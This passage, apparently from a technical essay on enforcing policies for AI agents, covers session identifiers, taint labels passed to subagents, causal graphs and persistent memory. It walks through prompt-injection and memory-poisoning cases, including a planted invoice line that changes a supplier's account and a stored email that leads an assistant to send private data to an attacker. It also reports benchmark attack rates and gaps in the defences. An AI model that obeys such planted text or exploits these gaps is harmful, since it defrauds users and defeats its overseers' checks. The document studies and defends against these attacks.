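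| Bind the identifier to an authenticated principal | Every person and background job needs its own credentials | Several people's requests appear under one identifier, or all staff appear as the same caller |
| Keep a second count under a wider key | Each payment has to wait for a shared store, and one user's parallel jobs draw on the same allowance | A user's payments for the day exceed the cap when added together, though no session exceeded it |
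| Migrate state when policies change | The company has to keep old events and write a conversion for each change | Conflict errors cluster after a policy update, and the sessions that follow start from zero |
| Fail closed when history is missing | A fault in the store stops payments, including urgent ones | A payment goes ahead with no record of a history check, or with an empty history for somebody who was active that day |

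AgentCore lets the application choose the identifier, which can be any string of up to 128 letters, digits and hyphens. To keep the agent from choosing it, the company could have its staff sign-in service create the identifier, attach it to each request and determine when a new conversation begins. AgentCore's gateway then puts the identifier and the original caller's identity in a signed token, which travels with the request to the agent and back through the gateway to the tool. Neither the agent nor any component along the way can alter the token. However, any company infrastructure that the request passes through has to forward the token, and this protection doesn't extend across AWS accounts or regions.

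Binding the identifier to a principal prevents users from accidentally sharing a history, as they can on gateways without authentication. With a shared history, one user can use up a colleague's limit or, worse, Ana's approval can satisfy the approval rule for a payment that Ben requests. On an authenticated gateway, AgentCore combines the identifier with the caller's identity, so Ana and Ben get separate histories even if they present the same identifier. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance applies the same principle to handles. Descope reports that the guidance is for servers to store state under the user's verified identity together with the handle, and never to accept possession of a handle as proof of identity.

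This binding separates different people's sessions, but it doesn't join one person's sessions together. The choice of principal also matters. AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). These identities could make logs clearer, but keying the spending rule to them would have the same weakness as keying it to agent instances.

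The second count closes the gap in the spending rule. A company could try to get it by giving each user a single, permanent policy session, but AgentCore handles only one authorisation request at a time per session, so Ana's parallel jobs would interfere with each other. AWS recommends narrow sessions for this reason, which conflicts with what a daily cap requires.

The gateway's separate rate limits can group requests by user across sessions. However, AWS lets customers set them only per second or per minute, and they count requests, tokens or connections instead of dollars. A limit of one transfer a minute still permits 1,440 a day. The limits also fail open, so the gateway allows requests when the limiting service is unavailable, and AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* advises against relying on them alone for security. Microsoft documents a wider limit for Azure Databricks that covers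 all traffic to an endpoint regardless of user, but it also applies per minute.

AWS's payment service comes closer because it tracks spending. *Create a payment session* describes a session with a time limit and an optional budget, after which the service denies further payments. AWS requires a user ID in each session's record, so the company can add up one person's spending across sessions, but each budget applies to only one session. The dependable way to enforce the company's rule is to keep a daily total for each user in the company's own database and have the enforcement point check it before every payment.

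Migration means calculating the state that the new rules would have reached on the old events. If the company kept the events, it can run them through the new version of each rule before anyone resumes work. This is mostly simple for the payments agent. The day's total and the "exposed" status carry over, and an approval carries over only if it meets the new conditions. Migration is harder when a new rule depends on something missing from the old events, such as an invoice number. It is then cautious to assume that prohibitions are in force and that no approvals have been given. AgentCore doesn't offer this conversion, so a company that relies on its sessions could change the rules just after midnight, when the daily total resets anyway. The company should also check that its application doesn't respond to every conflict error by automatically opening a new session and resending the payment.

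To fail closed, the enforcement point has to distinguish a user who has done nothing from a user whose record is lost, since both appear to have an empty history. The approval rule blocks the action in both cases, but the other two rules need evidence that the record is complete. For example, a nightly job could create an entry with a total of zero for every staff member. If Ana's entry is missing or the store doesn't respond, the enforcement point refuses her payments and external messages. The agent can still read ordinary files, but it should not open confidential ones, because the enforcement point could not record the access.

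According to AWS's documentation, an AgentCore gateway with history-dependent rules returns an error when a request has no identifier. AWS's August 2026 post on temporal policies says instead that the gateway generates an identifier, which would give each such request an empty history, so a company should confirm the behaviour on its own gateway. An unfamiliar identifier is valid and starts with an empty history, so the gateway doesn't fail closed when the history is missing. To find payments that escaped the check, the company can switch on tracing, which records whether a history-dependent evaluation ran for each request, and compare the traces with its bank statement. That comparison won't reveal payments that the gateway checked against an empty history, so the company also has to add up each user's payments across sessions.

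## Passing history and restrictions to subagents

Subagents can split a history even if no session restarts. Suppose the payments agent reads the payroll file and one of its subagents emails a supplier. An enforcement point that keeps a separate history for each agent instance would allow both actions. Keeping one history per user would catch this, but it would also block subagents that had no contact with the payroll data. A more precise method passes restrictions along the paths by which agents influence each other. Operating system researchers worked out how to do this for ordinary programs in the 2000s.

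### Labels in Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

Asbestos (2005), HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007) track which data each process (a running program) may have seen. Asbestos and HiStar are complete operating systems, while Flume adds the tracking to Linux and OpenBSD.

Flume has the simplest labels. Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, give each process a secrecy label and an integrity label, both of which are sets of tags. If the secrecy label contains the tag "payroll", the process may have seen payroll data. If the integrity label contains the tag "verified", every input to the process carried that endorsement. A process *p* without special privileges may send data to a process *q* only if

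*S*(*p*) ⊆ *S*(*q*) and *I*(*q*) ⊆ *I*(*p*)

where *S* is the secrecy label and *I* the integrity label. The condition on *S* keeps payroll data among processes that already carry the "payroll" tag. The condition on *I* stops a "verified" process from taking input from an unverified one. Flume treats the network as a process with empty labels, so a process tagged "payroll" can't send anything to it.

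A new process in Flume gets its creator's labels and privileges, unless the creator requests other settings that it is allowed to give. In HiStar, a new thread must be at least as tainted as its creator, except in categories of taint that the creator controls. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, states this rule as an inequality between labels. Without a rule like this, a tainted program could escape its restrictions by starting a clean copy of itself.

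The systems differ in how labels change when processes communicate. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, by Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, describes a system in which each process has a send label, which records its current contamination, and a receive label, which limits the contamination it can accept. The kernel drops any message that would exceed the limit. Otherwise, it delivers the message and raises the receiver's send label to at least the sender's level in every category. HiStar and Flume don't raise labels automatically, because programs could use the automatic changes to signal to each other. Instead, a process must ask for the tag before it reads the data.

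In all three systems, whoever creates a tag initially controls who may remove it. The creator of a "payroll" tag in Flume would typically let any process add the tag but keep the right to remove it. Any process may give up a "verified" tag, but only the certifier may add it. In one of Krohn and colleagues' examples, Bob wants to edit secret files with a text editor he doesn't trust. His shell, the program he uses to start other programs, keeps the right to remove his secrecy tag. It starts the editor with the tag but without that right, so the editor can work on the files but only the shell can release their contents.

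### Spawn, return and shared files

Agents can start with two taint labels, "confidential" and "untrusted", which show that a source of that kind may have influenced an agent or some data. "Confidential" corresponds to a secrecy tag, and "untrusted" to a missing integrity tag. Let *T* be the set of taint labels on an agent.

When a parent agent starts a subagent (its child), the child receives the parent's labels, so *T*(child) = *T*(parent). The enforcement point should set these labels, because if the model could request a child without them, an attacker could plant text that makes it do so. Flume's default of copying privileges is wrong for agents, since a child should not receive the right to remove labels unless someone deliberately grants it.

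When the child returns a result, the parent receives the child's labels, so *T*(parent) becomes *T*(parent) ∪ *T*(child). A clean parent might send the child to read a web page, and the child's answer may repeat text from the page. The parent doesn't have to accept the answer, however. Efstathopoulos and colleagues describe a mail reader that starts an untrusted program to open an attachment. The mail reader can set a taint limit on the port where it receives that program's messages, and the kernel discards any message that exceeds the limit. An enforcement point could similarly hold back a tainted result and tell the parent only that the subagent has finished.

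Subagents with the same parent can affect each other without any message passing through the parent. Suppose one subagent reads the payroll file and writes summary.csv to a shared folder, and another opens summary.csv and emails a supplier. If the second subagent started before the first returned, the rules for spawn and return don't give it the payroll file's label, so summary.csv has to carry that label itself. Flume fixes a file's labels when a process creates it, so a process tagged "payroll" can't write to an untagged file, and any process that reads a tagged file must first take on the tag. For agents, it may be more convenient to add labels to a file with each write, as long as every later reader receives them.

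### An empty context and a tainted instruction

Many agent frameworks can start a subagent with a fresh context that contains only an instruction from the parent. Such a subagent should not automatically get an empty history too. Suppose the company adds a rule that an agent influenced by untrusted text may not change a supplier's bank details.

| Event | What happens | With a separate history per agent | With inherited labels |
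|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payments agent reads an invoice from outside, which contains a planted line saying that Acme has changed banks | The parent becomes "untrusted" | The parent becomes "untrusted" |
| 2 | The agent starts a subagent and tells it to update Acme's account number | The subagent starts clean | The subagent starts as "untrusted" |
| 3 | The subagent proposes the change | The enforcement point allows it | The enforcement point blocks it |

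The subagent never saw the invoice, but the parent read it before writing the instruction. The planted line supplied the account number and led the parent to start the subagent. Searching the instruction for text copied from the invoice would not be a reliable alternative, because a planted line that persuaded the parent to delete "duplicate" supplier records might share no words with the resulting instruction.

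A subagent can start clean if nothing untrusted could have shaped its instruction. For example, the parent could create it before opening any invoices, or ordinary code could create it from a fixed template. Designers can reduce inherited taint by having the agent divide up the work before it reads outside material.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes three modes of memory inheritance, in which a child agent inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. The paper also proposes invariants, conditions that a framework should always maintain. A child's memory must stay within what its mode allows, its tool access must stay within its role, and by default only its direct parent or the main agent may terminate it.

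These modes control what a child knows, not what influenced its instruction. Cai and colleagues point out that a subagent started for a single task inherits a malicious payload only if the payload is in the prompt it receives. This helps, because planted text that a child never sees can't influence it directly. But the subagent in the example could satisfy the memory invariant and still change the account number, so the enforcement point should pass on the label in all three modes.

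For partial inheritance, Cai and colleagues suggest dividing the parent's memory into segments, marking each with a sensitivity such as public, task-local or privileged, and giving the child only the segments its role is cleared for. This would keep payroll data from a subagent that doesn't need it. It would do less against planted text, because an outside invoice containing such text may not be sensitive, so each segment would also need a mark for its origin. Their proposal depends on accurate marking when the agent writes to its memory, a problem they leave to future work.

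### FORGE: a causal graph instead of a session

Labels briefly summarise past events. FORGE, the enforcement system that Palumbo and colleagues built, instead keeps a graph of events and computes the labels when an agent proposes an action. An arrow from one event to another means the earlier event may have influenced the later one.

The graph is based on a happens-before relation, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced for distributed systems. Event *u* happens before event *v* in any of these cases:

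- The same agent, tool or other component produced *u* and later *v*.
- *u* is a message that a component received before producing *v*.
- *u* is a tool call and *v* is its result, or *u* is a result that a component observed before producing *v*.
- A chain of such steps leads from *u* to *v*.

If no chain connects two events, they are concurrent, even if the log lists one above the other.

Policies are written in Datalog, a language of logical rules. Two rules define taint:

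- Tainted(*e*) if UntrustedInput(*e*).
- Tainted(*e*) if DependsOn(*e*, *f*) and Tainted(*f*).

The second rule is recursive, so it follows influence across any number of steps. In the Acme example, the invoice is an untrusted input. The parent's instruction depends on the invoice, the subagent's output depends on the instruction, and the proposed change depends on that output. Applying the recursive rule three times marks the change as tainted. A matching pair of rules tracks sensitive data. FORGE's sample policy blocks an external message that depends on both untrusted and sensitive input. That policy is looser than the company's confidentiality rule because it would permit a leak that the agent caused without any planted text.

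FORGE assumes that each model output may depend on every message in the model's context. Extra arrows in the graph cause unnecessary blocking, but a missing arrow leaves part of the history out. Shared files need particular care because FORGE links a tool's result to the message that started the call. A designer should check that reading summary.csv also creates a link to whoever wrote it.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two FORGE policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an old model. The first, a label policy from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids consequential tool calls once the context contains untrusted content. The second, their own provenance policy, checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases, five times each. The table gives the results with the user's request repeated to the agent after each batch of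 tool results.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the label policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both FORGE policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the label policy reduced the share of ordinary work completed by 50 percentage points and the provenance policy reduced it by 21. Mean running time rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 with the provenance policy and 10.2 with the label policy. Each run used a single agent, so these results don't show how well taint passes to subagents.

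Palumbo and colleagues did test how approvals pass between agents, using a five-agent system that looks up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. Their policy required each instance of an agent to have a supervisor's approval. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. FORGE blocked 40 calls because each delegation started a new agent session that needed its own approval. The agents then got approval and tried again, which increased the mean time from 59 to 67 seconds and the mean cost by about 20%. This fits the earlier point that prohibitions need wide windows and approvals need narrow ones, so a subagent should inherit its parent's taint but not its parent's approvals.

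A causal history and a session can each include events that the other omits. In the table, subagents share their parent's session.

| Past event | In the session? | In the causal history of the subagent's action? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in another session read the payroll file and sent this subagent a message about it | No | Yes, if FORGE recorded the message |
| A sibling read the payroll file, but nothing from it reached this subagent | Yes | No |
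| A sibling paid $6,000 | Yes | No, unless this subagent learned of it |
| Ana withdrew an approval in a message to the parent, after the parent had started this subagent | Yes | No, until the news reaches the subagent |

Leaving out the sibling's reading of the payroll file avoids needless blocking, but it is an error to leave out the payment, because the spending rule needs a total that includes every payment, whatever its cause. Datalog policies can use such a total if the company's database supplies it as a fact.

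The withdrawn approval also needs a record outside the causal history. Cai and colleagues propose an append-only log that the parent controls and all its children can see. Before a child acts on something it inherited, it checks the log for a later revocation. For an approval, the enforcement point should make this check, because a manipulated child might skip it.

For a single agent with one continuous conversation, the causal history is almost the same as the session, because everything the agent has read may have influenced its next action. The graph is more useful when several agents divide the work. The provenance policy's higher task completion on AgentDojo came from checking individual actions and arguments, not from a shorter list of past events.

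### Bounded Agents: narrowing authority at each hop

Taint labels record what influenced a subagent. A designer also has to decide what authority the subagent receives. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), a signed record of authority that passes from a person to an agent and on to its subagents. Each principal in the chain has a scope with four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and forbidden combinations of actions *X*. At each hop, the enforcement point combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

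(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

A subagent has only the permissions that are in both its parent's scope and its own, and it is subject to every forbidden combination from either scope. Suppose the payments agent may read invoices and payroll files, pay suppliers and send email. It starts a subagent whose role permits reading invoices and the staff directory, and sending email. The subagent can read invoices and send email. It can't read the directory, because its parent can't, and it can't make payments, because its role doesn't include them.

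The enforcement point checks those combinations against the actions already taken in the session, including actions by agents higher in the chain. If the parent reads the payroll file and *X* forbids combining a confidential read with an external message, the subagent can't send the email. A forbidden pair applies in either order, so it would also stop the agent from opening the payroll file after sending a harmless email, which the company's confidentiality rule allows. Muruaga's implementation also supports ordered sequences, and "confidential read, then external message" expresses the rule exactly.

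The subagent also inherits its parent's count of how much budget has been used. APC sets ceilings on six quantities, including hops, irreversible effects and computation. It has no ceiling in dollars, but the company's cap could work the same way. If the agent has paid $7,000 for Ana when it starts a subagent, the subagent's count starts at $7,000 and it can pay at most $3,000. Two subagents running in parallel could still each spend that same $3,000, and preventing this requires dividing the budget or sharing a running total.

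Muruaga proves that a child's resources and remaining budget never exceed its parent's. Intersection can't add resources. The remaining budget can't grow because the ceiling can't rise and the child's used budget starts at the parent's figure. An attacker who takes over a subagent can therefore do no more than its scope and remaining budget allow. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) use the proof-checking language Lean to prove similar properties for an agent runtime at Amazon. A child's grant at spawn never exceeds its parent's, and a parent lends budget to its children instead of creating more. The budget proof covers one batch of loans, but not later loans or repayments.

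Only 99 of the 3,154 test cases in Muruaga's evaluation involve delegation. Muruaga wrote these scenarios, with chains of two to eight hops. APC gave the expected verdict in all of them, allowing the action in 23 and blocking it in 76. This shows that the code follows its specification, but not how it would handle delegation in real work.

The other tests mostly use public benchmarks with a single agent. On AgentDojo, Muruaga simulated a model under an attacker's control by inserting the benchmark's attack call after the first legitimate tool call. Attacks that send data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without APC, depending on the type, and in none with it. APC cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Those reductions came mainly from comparing each action with a task description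 fixed at the start.

On InjecAgent, another benchmark, APC blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the policy, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded, so APC's protection depends on how complete its list of forbidden combinations is. APC also did little to stop harmful single actions within the agent's permissions, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks still succeeded.

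The checks took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile on an idle laptop-class processor, excluding network delays and the model's running time. The drop in task success was more serious. Across 949 AgentDojo cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 13.9 percentage points when APC refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

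Muruaga assumes that the adversary can't act across sessions. One attack in a set written to defeat APC reads data in one session and sends it in another. APC allows this because each session has its own record of past actions. Inheritance along the chain therefore doesn't solve the problem of restarts.

### When inherited taint blocks too much

The main objection to inheriting labels is that they soon block everything. Suppose the payments agent starts five subagents and each reads one email from outside. Once the first subagent returns its result, the parent is labelled "untrusted", and so is every subagent it starts from then on. Within hours, no agent in the group may change a supplier's details. Efstathopoulos and colleagues expected the same problem in a web server that handles many users' data, because it would collect every user's label and soon be unable to reply to anyone. The FIDES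 label policy's results on AgentDojo suggest that the objection is serious even with a single agent.

Asbestos deals with this partly through event processes, which let one server keep separate memory and labels for each user, so that one user's data doesn't contaminate the replies to another. A company could similarly start a new subagent for each supplier's email, from a parent that hasn't read any of the emails. But the parent usually needs something back, and an ordinary text reply would bring the label with it.

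One solution is to review the reply before it reaches the parent. Zeldovich and colleagues demonstrate this in HiStar with a virus scanner of more than 40,000 lines of code, which must read private files but should not be able to leak them. A 110-line program called wrap starts the scanner with a taint that cuts it off from the network. Only wrap can remove this taint, and it passes the scanner's result to the user. The files' privacy then depends on wrap being correct, so the user doesn't have to trust the scanner.

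For agents, the reviewer could be a person or a short program. Another language model is a weaker choice if it has to read the tainted text, because the text may persuade it too. People also make mistakes, as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did. The reviewer should also have narrow powers. In Asbestos, a program that may release one user's data has no right to release anyone else's, so a fault in it exposes only that user's data.

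A typed return value leaves less to review because the subagent must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, a date, or a choice from a list, and ordinary code rejects anything else. Zeldovich and colleagues apply this idea to passwords, where the code that checks a password should reveal only whether it was correct. The form limits how much information each answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and an amount up to $10,000 in whole cents carries about 20 bits, while free text has no useful limit. Even small answers add up, since 20 yes-or-no questions can pick out one salary from a million possible values. For confidential data, the enforcement point would therefore also have to limit the number of answers.

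Typed values are better suited to untrusted data because an amount or a date can't contain a planted instruction, though it can still be false. Suppose a subagent reads Acme's invoice and returns only a supplier from the approved list, an invoice number in a fixed format, an amount and a due date. The enforcement point can pass these fields to the parent without marking the parent "untrusted", so the parent can carry on with other suppliers' work. But planted text may have changed the amount, so the payment should keep its own mark until code has matched the fields to a purchase order or Ana has checked them. The account number should come from the company's supplier records, never from the subagent's reply.

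## Carrying taint between sessions through persistent memory

The labels described so far pass between agents that work on one job. Persistent memory can also carry taint between sessions, because the payments agent can save a sentence from an email today and act on it weeks later in a different session. If labels last for only one run, the saved sentence is no longer marked as coming from the email. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage* that FIDES, whose label policy Palumbo and colleagues tested, has this problem because it erases its labels when a run ends.

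### One supplier note over two sessions

Suppose the company keeps its rule that an agent influenced by untrusted text may not change a supplier's bank details. An email that appears to come from Acme gives a false account number, and the agent saves the number in a note.

| Event | Session | What happens | If labels last one run | If memories keep their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 2 March | The agent reads the email | Session A becomes "untrusted" | Session A becomes "untrusted" |
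| 2 | A, 2 March | The agent saves a note with Acme's "new" account number | The note has no label | The note is "untrusted" |
| 3 | B, 23 March | Ana asks the agent to bring Acme's record up to date | Session B is clean | Session B is clean |
| 4 | B, 23 March | The agent retrieves the note | Session B stays clean | Session B becomes "untrusted" |
| 5 | B, 23 March | The agent proposes to change the account number | The enforcement point allows it | The enforcement point blocks it |

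Nothing in session B looks suspicious on its own. Ana's request is genuine, and the agent reads only its own notes. Grouping events by user wouldn't help much. A window that starts at midnight leaves out an email from three weeks ago. A window long enough to include it would also include every other outside email the agent has read for Ana since then, so the policy would block every change she asked for.

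A "confidential" label can carry over in the same way. If Ana's note about payroll costs had been labeled "confidential", it would have put her afternoon session in the "exposed" state.

### The simplest sound policy

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a policy with one label, "tainted", and four rules. Every session starts without the label.

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent uses a tool that reads an untrusted source, or retrieves a tainted memory.
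2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new memory takes the label that the session has at the moment of writing.
4. The enforcement point blocks all sensitive tools in a tainted session.

The paper proves that an attack of the kind in the table can't succeed under these rules. Suppose it did, and session B made a sensitive call. By rule 4, session B was clean at that point. The planted text could influence session B only if the agent had retrieved the memory that contained it. Session A wrote that memory after reading an untrusted source, so rules 1 to 3 made it tainted, and retrieving it made session B tainted too, which contradicts session B being clean when it made the call.

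Under Rule 3, the order of events matters. If the application saves Ana's typed instructions before the agent opens any email, those memories stay clean. If the agent saves them an hour later, they carry the label of everything it has read in between.

The proof assumes that the labels are complete. Das and colleagues note that it doesn't cover an agent that gets tainted content into an untainted memory, or that passes information through a channel outside the rules. For the payments agent, a calendar entry, a draft email or a spreadsheet comment therefore counts as memory if a later session can read it.

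### Trojan Hippo Bench: attacks, defences and costs

The benchmark tests this policy and three others on a simulated email assistant. The user is honest, and the attacker can only send email. The assistant reads the attacker's email, and its memory system stores some of the text. In a later session, the user mentions something private about money, health, tax, a legal case or identity documents, and the stored text leads the assistant to mail the user's message to the attacker. An attempt succeeds only if that mail contains all the personal information in the message. To make the test demanding, a search program rewrote the attack email for up to 40 rounds, separately for each topic and system. The researchers then measured success on cases the search hadn't used.

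They tried four kinds of memory:

- an explicit list of facts that the assistant sees in every session
- Mem0, a widely used system in which a model extracts facts and each turn retrieves the ten most relevant
- a search over pieces of old conversations
- a sliding window that keeps the most recent conversation in the model's context

The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. The last column is the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task, using the conversation search.

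| Defence | Attacks: fact list | Attacks: Mem0 | Attacks: conversation search | Attacks: sliding window | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Store only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| Store nothing after an untrusted read | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 71% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable | 89% |
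| The four-rule taint policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5-mini and no defence, attacks succeeded in 15 to 85% of cases, depending on the memory system. The success rate was already high in the first session after the assistant read the email, and it showed no downward trend over the next 100 sessions. It also varied with the order of the harmless sessions. Of 20 reshuffled trials with the sliding window, 14 had a success rate of 100% and the rest had much lower rates.

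The taint policy's 71% average comes from five kinds of task that worked about as well as before and two that failed every time. Both of the failing kinds require the assistant to read the inbox and then send a reply, and one fails even though the user has dictated the reply's content. Storing nothing after an untrusted read has the same average but breaks different tasks, those that depend on remembering something from a session in which the assistant read email. Storing only the user's messages mainly stops the assistant from recalling its own earlier suggestions.

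The payments agent reads invoices by email and then pays them, so it could do very little if the company treated every payment as sensitive under rule 4. The company could reserve this policy for changes to bank details and similar actions, and check ordinary payments against purchase orders and supplier records.

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on newer models. Without a defence, the attack never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, but with the conversation search and the sliding window, it succeeded in 20% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 80% against Kimi K2.5. A resistant model therefore helps a great deal, but a company that relied on one would have to retest whenever it changed models.

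The rerun also exposed a fault in the benchmark's code for the taint policy. With the model GLM-5 and two of the memory systems, 4 of 40 attacks succeeded, which the proof appears to rule out. The email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component, but the email sending tool checked a different one. The theorem is still correct, but it applies only to code that follows the four rules on every path.

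### MemLineage: signed memories and weighted links

The four-rule policy gives every memory the label of its whole session, while MemLineage, built by Ouyang and Hou, records where each memory came from. Each entry contains its text, its writer, a trust level, a list of parent entries and a weight for each parent. The writer signs the entry cryptographically, so changing its trust level invalidates the signature. A separate append-only log makes missing entries detectable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident records.

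A signature alone doesn't solve the supplier note problem. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the agent summarises an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieves only the summary in the next. The summary has a valid signature from a trusted writer, so a system that checks only signatures allows a sensitive action. MemLineage blocks the action because the summary is still linked to the document.

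The links form a graph in which each edge from a parent *p* to a new memory *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1. The weight estimates how much the parent influenced the new memory. MemLineage then applies a threshold *τ*:

risk(*c*) = the highest risk(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*

An outside document has the highest risk level. A new memory counts as trusted if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold. An outside document's taint therefore reaches the end of a chain of memories if the weight of every edge in the chain exceeds the threshold.

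The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had retrieved when it wrote the memory. The label then survives a chain of any length, provided the threshold is below 1. Alternatively, a second language model can judge how much each parent influenced the memory, so that irrelevant items don't taint it. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which the judge's confidence falls each time a summary is summarized again. The first edge gets a weight of 0.9 and each later edge gets 0.7 times the previous weight, so the weight at step *k* is 0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1).

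| Step | Weight | Above 0.5? | Above 0.3? | Above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.309 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.216 | No | No | Yes |

MemLineage compares each edge with the threshold separately, so one weak edge is enough to drop the label. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four steps and is lost at the fifth. The fifth memory then counts as trusted, and so does anything derived from it alone. To protect a chain of five steps, the threshold has to be below 0.216. Raising the threshold lets more taint escape, although a higher value may sound stricter. Under this schedule, even a threshold of 0.1 loses the label at the eighth step. A designer who tested only single summaries would see a weight of 0.9 and could easily set the threshold far too high.

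These weights are scripted, because Ouyang and Hou's main tests use a harness in which fixed code plays the attacker and supplies the judge's scores, so each test gives the same result on every run. The tests show that MemLineage's code carries a label across sessions and that its gate blocks the action when the label arrives. MemLineage stopped all three scripted attacks, while signatures alone stopped one. The tests don't measure how often a real model would obey a planted memory, or how accurately a real judge would score influence. The runs with live models are small. GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, but the 95% interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%.

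The harness also shows where MemLineage fails. The action went through when the agent saved a memory without declaring its parent, when the judge gave the untrusted parent a weight of only 0.2 against a threshold of 0.3, and at the end of the five-step chain. A strict mode closes the first gap by blocking sensitive actions based on memories without parents, but it also stops the agent from acting on a reminder the user entered directly unless the user confirms it again.

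### Whole-session labels or estimated sources

Designers disagree about whether a memory should inherit its session's label or get a label based on its own sources. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue for the second in *AgentKernel*, which presents their design for an agent operating system. Their example is a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. A single session label would have to be both "secret" and "untrusted", and a memory of the user's harmless preference would inherit both.

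AgentKernel instead assigns a label to each memory in five steps. It divides the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts possible memories, and identifies the segments that support each one. It then searches for the least restrictive label under which the memory is still supported, within a set loss of usefulness. If several labels qualify and none is stricter than another, it keeps them all. In the example, the preference stays trusted and public.

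Whole-session labels are a problem here because taint spreads through the memory store. Suppose a fraction *f* of memories is tainted and a session retrieves ten at random. The chance that the session stays clean is (1 − *f*)^10, which is 35% if a tenth of the store is tainted and 11% if a fifth is. Each tainted session writes more tainted memories. Real retrieval isn't random, but the payments agent reads outside email all day, so almost every session could start tainted within weeks.

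Estimating a memory's sources can instead mark a tainted memory as trusted. AgentKernel's third step looks for segments that support a memory, but a segment can influence a memory without supporting it. Wang and colleagues separate support from influence throughout their survey, noting that a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Suppose an email leads the agent to save one sentence from Ana's instructions and leave out the qualification that followed. Only Ana's message supports the saved sentence, so the memory would count as trusted even though the email determined its content. Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels depend on dividing the conversation correctly, and that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries. They argue for the design but don't measure how often the labels would be wrong.

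*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, an auditor that stores a provenance graph on disk, attaches labels to saved memories and restores those labels when the memories are retrieved. When the agent later uses a sensitive tool, NeuroTaint first looks for the source's wording or meaning in the tool call. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without that source. In one test case, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report days later. NeuroTaint finds the link, but FIDES misses it because it has information from only the second session.

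On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built, NeuroTaint found 187 of 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES found 108 and raised 106. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content whose meaning had faded through repeated paraphrase or storage, the weakness that the five-step chain illustrates. Most of its false alarms came from text that only shared a topic with the source. These are good results for an audit, and NeuroTaint runs after the agent has acted. If it were used as a gate to block actions, it would have let through about one harmful flow in fifteen, and an attacker could look for wording that it misses.

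Whole-session labels mostly err by blocking too much, while estimates can err by allowing a harmful action. For bank details, blocking too much does less harm. The company should therefore use the session's label to decide whether to block an action, and use estimates to choose which memories a person reviews first. It can make an exception when Ana types a value into a field and ordinary code copies it directly into memory, because the model had no chance to alter the text.

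Checking where each argument of a call came from can also recover some of the lost work, without giving the memory a more lenient label. Ouyang and Hou compared this check with blocking on the whole context, using 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Blocking on the whole context completed none of the tasks. A gate that required each sensitive argument to come from an approved source completed 9 and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. Under such a gate, the payments agent could pay Acme with an untrusted note in its context, as long as the account number came from the supplier records and the amount from a matched purchase order. The trusted sources in the test were labelled in advance, and a company would have to label its own.

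### Removing a memory's taint by review

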